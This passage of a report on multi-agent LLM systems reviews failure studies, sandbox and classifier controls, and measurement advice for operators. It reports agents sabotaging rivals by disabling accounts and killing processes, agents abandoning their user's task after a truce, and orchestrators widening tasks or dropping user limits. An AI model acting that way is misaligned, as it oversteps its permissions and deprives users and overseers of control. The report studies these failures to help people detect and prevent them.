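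*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The agents started with a list of 60 statements and 47 results from the earlier project. One agent led 999 helpers. The prompt instructed the lead to divide the work and the helpers to ask the lead about any unclear task.

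The system itself enforced most of the limits on scope. Every agent had a separate sandbox with no internet access and could reach the shared code and database only through a gateway. Agents wrote to their own branches of the code, and a grader checked what they submitted to the main branch. A classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it took effect, which is stricter than auto mode's treatment of edits inside a project. A second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

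Coordination relied more on the agents' cooperation. They used the shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and they decided for themselves how to organise it. Separate sandboxes also solved the problem of agents running out of memory, disk space or processing power. When teams of 100 agents shared one machine, these shortages forced more than half of the runs to stop or restart.

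A single successful run with all these controls can't show which of them were necessary. Formal proof is also an unusually favourable case, because Lean can check almost everything the user cares about. A business that put 1,000 agents to work on its invoicing software would have no equivalent of Lean, and would have to write separate checks for the files, dependencies and live systems that the agents must leave alone.

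## Deciding whether older findings apply to current systems

Most of MAST's traces come from models of 2024 and early 2025, while a model released in November 2026 led 1,000 agents through the Fermat proof. Whether MAST's findings still apply to a system built today depends on what caused the failures. Failures caused by how the agents were organised should persist when an operator switches to a better model, but many of those caused by the models themselves should already have disappeared.

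Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models won't be enough, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when their structure is flawed. Other papers tend to treat this as settled. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents the conjecture as a finding and uses it to argue for redundancy and voting over better individual agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that such systems fail "in production" at rates of 41% to 87%, and that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination, not from the models. The 41% to 87% range is MAST's failure rates on benchmark tasks, not in production. The 79% matches the sum of two category shares in MAST's second version, but those categories describe what went wrong, not whether the model or the design caused it.

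### Two explanations for the same failures

Some results do fit the conjecture. The same Qwen model failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. Xu and colleagues found that models almost never took a reserved action when they worked alone, but took one in 11.7% of tasks when they worked in hierarchies. Even a capable subagent can't obey a rule that its brief leaves out. But the orchestrator that wrote the brief is also a model, and a better one might have included the rule.

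The opposing view is that much of what Cemri and colleagues recorded was weak instruction-following, a problem largely fixed in newer models. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, provides an example. One of its methods, AgentVerse, starts by asking a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors caused between about 20% and 57% of AgentVerse's failures, depending on the benchmark. A model that reliably followed the format would avoid those failures without any change to how the agents are organised.

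Developers also find that newer models need less instruction. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. This is evidence that old prompts have become unnecessary, but the piece does not report how often the new models break limits on scope.

The two views make different predictions, and researchers can test them by changing the model while keeping the organisation fixed, or the reverse.

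### Newer models under MAST's labels

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on diagnosing cloud-service outages, using the ITBench benchmark. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, including Cemri and Pan, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from this kind of task. Both publications report the same gaps for the same three models, so they probably describe the same runs and count as one piece of evidence.

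| Model | Root causes found | Failure modes per failed run | Incorrect verification, failed runs | Incorrect verification, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

With the same agent program, the strongest model had about half as many kinds of failure per failed run as the weakest. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of traces and Gemini-3-Flash in none. GPT-OSS-120B's actions failed to match its reasoning in 94% of traces, compared with 31% for Gemini-3-Flash. This is good evidence that some of MAST's failure modes become rarer with better models.

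It is weaker evidence about teams, because each of these agents worked alone. They still showed reasoning-action mismatch and task derailment, which MAST classifies as inter-agent misalignment. In MAST's final version, those two modes make up nearly two-thirds of that category (20.6 of 32.3 percentage points). Neither mode needs a second agent, so the category's share can't be the share of failures caused by working in a team.

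Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. That link is partly circular, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has by definition verified incorrectly. They also list incorrect verification among the failures from which agents recover. That is plausible for the two weaker models, because 43% and 50% of their successful runs were labelled as containing it.

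Step repetition, the most common mode in MAST, had no such link. It appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent checking whether a service is recovering has to query the same measurement again, so steps labeled as repetition are often sensible. Sebin and colleagues also found that agents disobeyed the task specification in many successful runs, for example by ignoring a required order of steps but still identifying the cause.

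The percentages that Jha and colleagues report for MAST's 14 failure modes don't confirm MAST's rates on newer models. They present the figures as the prevalence in their own runs, but these are MAST's published shares, apart from rounding. Sebin and colleagues' comparison of manual and structural changes is also poor evidence that structure matters more than prompts. They say that manual changes such as prompt engineering improve performance by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes improve it by up to 53%. But in the MAST experiments, ChatDev gained 15.6 points from a new topology, which is a structural change, and 9.4 points from new prompts.

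Jha and colleagues offer better evidence on design. They used an ordinary program, instead of the model, to control what to examine next, what to record and when to stop. The model then judged one service at a time. On a measure that requires a correct diagnosis in most repeated runs, this system scored seven times as high on average as agents that controlled themselves. The program also organised the evidence and the map of dependencies for the model, so we can't attribute the whole gain to moving control out of the model. But a stronger model alone hadn't solved the control problem, since Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its stated plan in over half of cases.

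### Groups of Claude agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with groups of agents that all ran on Claude models. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A subagent that takes a brief and returns a report works as a tool, so an operator with this arrangement can expect fewer of the problems below than one whose agents share a workspace without a coordinator.

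One experiment had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

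The group found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but about half of the group's flaws lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had instructions to look. Within those directories, the group found roughly five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore came from a wider scope. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would have found more than either alone.

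Agents in that experiment didn't depend on each other's work. In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. Anthropic tried one prompt that told the agents to form teams, one that prescribed the types of team, and one that made a single agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

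How the agents worked depended heavily on the model. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of code changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and kept merging their work. These results count against the idea that a better organisational structure fixes weak coordination. However, the prompts were a fairly mild change in organisation, since every group used the same forum and repository.

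In another experiment, three agents had incompatible instructions to convert the same program to different languages, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, agents assumed that the others were obstructing them and began to sabotage their work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. No user had asked for this, so an agent that respects a limit when working alone may not respect it when competing with another agent.

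The endings differed by model. Across 120 runs for each model, 98% of Mythos 5's ended in a truce, while most of Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's ended by force or never settled. Truces didn't always give users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up the task their own user had set.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence, but its results support a narrower claim, that general capability doesn't always predict how well agents coordinate. Newer models usually coordinated better, including in the test described earlier, where Mythos 5 groups combined their private facts far better than the rest. But Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, and some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before making peace. All the agents in each group also ran on one company's models, often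 the same model, which may not be true of agents that meet outside a test.

### When a better model does more than the user asked

Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 suggests that newer models can replace one failure with another. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 coordinates teams of subagents well, makes good use of agents that check others' work, and completes full tasks instead of leaving placeholders. Completing full tasks would prevent failures like the one in MetaGPT's chess program, which had a comment in place of most of the rules.

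But the same guide warns that Opus 5 can expand a task by adding steps nobody requested or by deciding for itself what the task should be. It recommends telling the model to deliver what the user asked for "at the scope intended". If the request seems mistaken, the model should say so briefly and continue as asked, without "quietly narrowing, widening, or transforming it".

In a system with an orchestrator, scope expansion can be harder to notice than disobedience. The orchestrator might decide that the invoice fix should include tidying the date library and write this into a brief. The subagent that edits the library would then be following its instructions exactly, so only comparing the brief with the user's request would reveal the problem.

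The guide gives no rate for this behaviour, so it can't show whether newer models exceed their scope more often. It does show that the balance between doing too little and doing too much could change without changing MAST's share for disobedience, which combines the two. The behaviour also differs between closely related models. Anthropic's index of prompting guides lists "initiative and scope" among the differences between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5.

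### One agent compared with a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied how the agents were organised but kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program joins together, a centralised team with an orchestrator, a decentralised team whose agents debate, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and messages between peers. The study covers 260 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark. Its newest models are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

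The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

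Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't divide well. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

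The invoice fix is closer to the last two rows of the table than to the first. The small losses on software bugs are uncertain because each result came from only 20 tasks per model, but they give no reason to expect a gain.

Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the coding and command-line tasks. It failed on office tasks, where decentralised teams gained a little over a single-agent baseline of 62.9%. The threshold is also imprecise, because it comes from dividing one estimated effect, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the first could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155. The statistical term for this ceiling is not significant after correction for multiple tests. There is firm evidence for a different claim, that scores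 are higher on tasks where single agents already do well.

The matched budget also affects whether the findings apply. Kim and colleagues tested whether a team makes better use of the same resources than a single agent, with an average of only 4,800 tokens per trial, but in practice people often give a team more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov discuss a related objection from Ao and colleagues, that a team usually differs from a single agent in how much information it can reach. If a team has more searches or more room to read, its gain may come from the extra information rather than from how it is organised.

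To avoid this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template in five arrangements and had it forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, without web search. They split the error in the forecasts, known as the Brier score, into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Two arrangements with equal scores could therefore have different weaknesses. Three of the researchers' five predictions about these weaknesses were right, but no difference between two arrangements was significant after correction for multiple tests. With one strong model, the effect of organisation was too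 small to establish on 100 questions. The arrangements could still use different total amounts of computing, and forecasting is very different from editing files.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested whether one agent could play every role in a team, one after another, in a single conversation. With GPT-4o mini, the single agent matched the teams on most benchmarks. The largest loss was on questions that require combining several documents, where switching to a single agent lowered one workflow's score from 72.1 to 68.4 and its estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53. That saving assumes ideal reuse of text the model has already processed. When the researchers measured speed on a small Qwen model, the single agent was about as fast as the team in one workflow and slightly slower in the other.

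The study also includes a proof that the single agent and the team behave identically under certain conditions. The proof assumes that each role sees the same history in both versions, so it doesn't cover subagents with separate contexts. In a single conversation, the user's limits also don't have to be passed from one agent to another.

Results with newer models are similar. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent to a planner-executor pair on 729 tasks in business software. Both designs used the same model and tools.

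| Model | Success, single | Success, pair | Cost per task, single | Cost per task, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 74.8% | $0.56 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 78.8% | $1.22 | $1.41 |

The pair also took more than 50% longer per task. For Sonnet, a 2.1-point gain may justify a second agent if the difference is real, but Opus gained nothing from one. Subagents still help a little with web research. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that they improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs. Anthropic reported a far larger gain, 90.2%, for its 2025 research system. The gap might mean that better models need teams less, but the two figures come from different tests.

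### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause within a run, not how much more often the run fails. The study's average success rates imply that single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. So independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, while centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, failed at almost the same rate as single agents.

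The orchestrator helped most with forgotten context. Agents failed to use something already established 15.8% to 25.2% of the time when working alone and 8.3% of the time in centralised teams. This measure covers facts about the task, so it doesn't show that an orchestrator is equally good at keeping track of what a user has forbidden. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures (12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams), probably because their agents had to coordinate with both the orchestrator and each other.

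*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed a single error through a system by planting it in the first agent's instructions and measuring how many agents adopted it. In chains such as MetaGPT, the error advanced one stage at a time. In densely connected groups it could spread much faster, because an agent may hear it from several others. If each exposure independently persuades an agent with probability p, then after k exposures:

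probability of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If, for illustration, each message independently has a 30% chance of persuading the agent, three messages will persuade it 66% of the time. If one subagent wrongly reports that the date library is open for editing, an operator would have more time to intercept the claim when agents pass messages along a chain than when they all post to a shared forum.

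Agents that run on the same model may agree without persuading each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents competing for a shared system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. A second agent's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's, especially if both agents run on the same model and read the same brief.

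### What to measure again

Before relying on a published rate, an operator should check that it comes from a similar model, topology and type of task, and whether it counts runs or labels. Few published rates will pass this check. Pitre and colleagues likewise say that their catalogue still needs validation in deployed systems. Operators can put off measuring some failures, such as formatting errors and placeholder code, if a sample of recent traces shows none. The following are worth measuring on one's own traces, because the published figures vary too much, mix different problems or don't exist.

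| Failure | Problem with the published rate | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| A brief drops or weakens a limit | Ranged from 1% to 67.5% of tasks across the models in Xu and colleagues' deep hierarchies | Briefs that don't preserve the user's limits |
| An agent breaks a limit it received | MAST's mode 1.1 also includes missing features | Forbidden changes and tool calls, in successful runs too |
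| The orchestrator widens the task | Anthropic describes the tendency in Opus 5 without a rate | Work in the briefs that the user didn't request |
| Agents continue after they should stop | 94 or 3 runs in 100 with the same model, depending on the framework | Actions after the stopping condition |
| A check approves a bad result | Varies by model, and appears in successful runs | Approved results that a test or person rejects |
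| The orchestrator starts too many subagents | MAST has no mode for it | Subagents per run, compared with any cap |

The operator should run each task several times, because one success can be luck. Jha and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash diagnosed 89% of incidents correctly at least once, but only 74% of incidents correctly in most of its attempts. Running the same tasks with a single agent under the same limits shows how much of the problem comes from delegation.

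A small sample without a breach is weak evidence that a system keeps its limits. A system that breaks a limit in 10% of runs has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a breach. Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 clean runs. Even that may not be enough evidence for a limit that protects a live database, so the operator should enforce such a limit in the system whatever the measured rate. Operators should also measure again after changing a model, even if they change only the orchestrator or only the subagents, because two models can together break limits that each rarely breaks alone.
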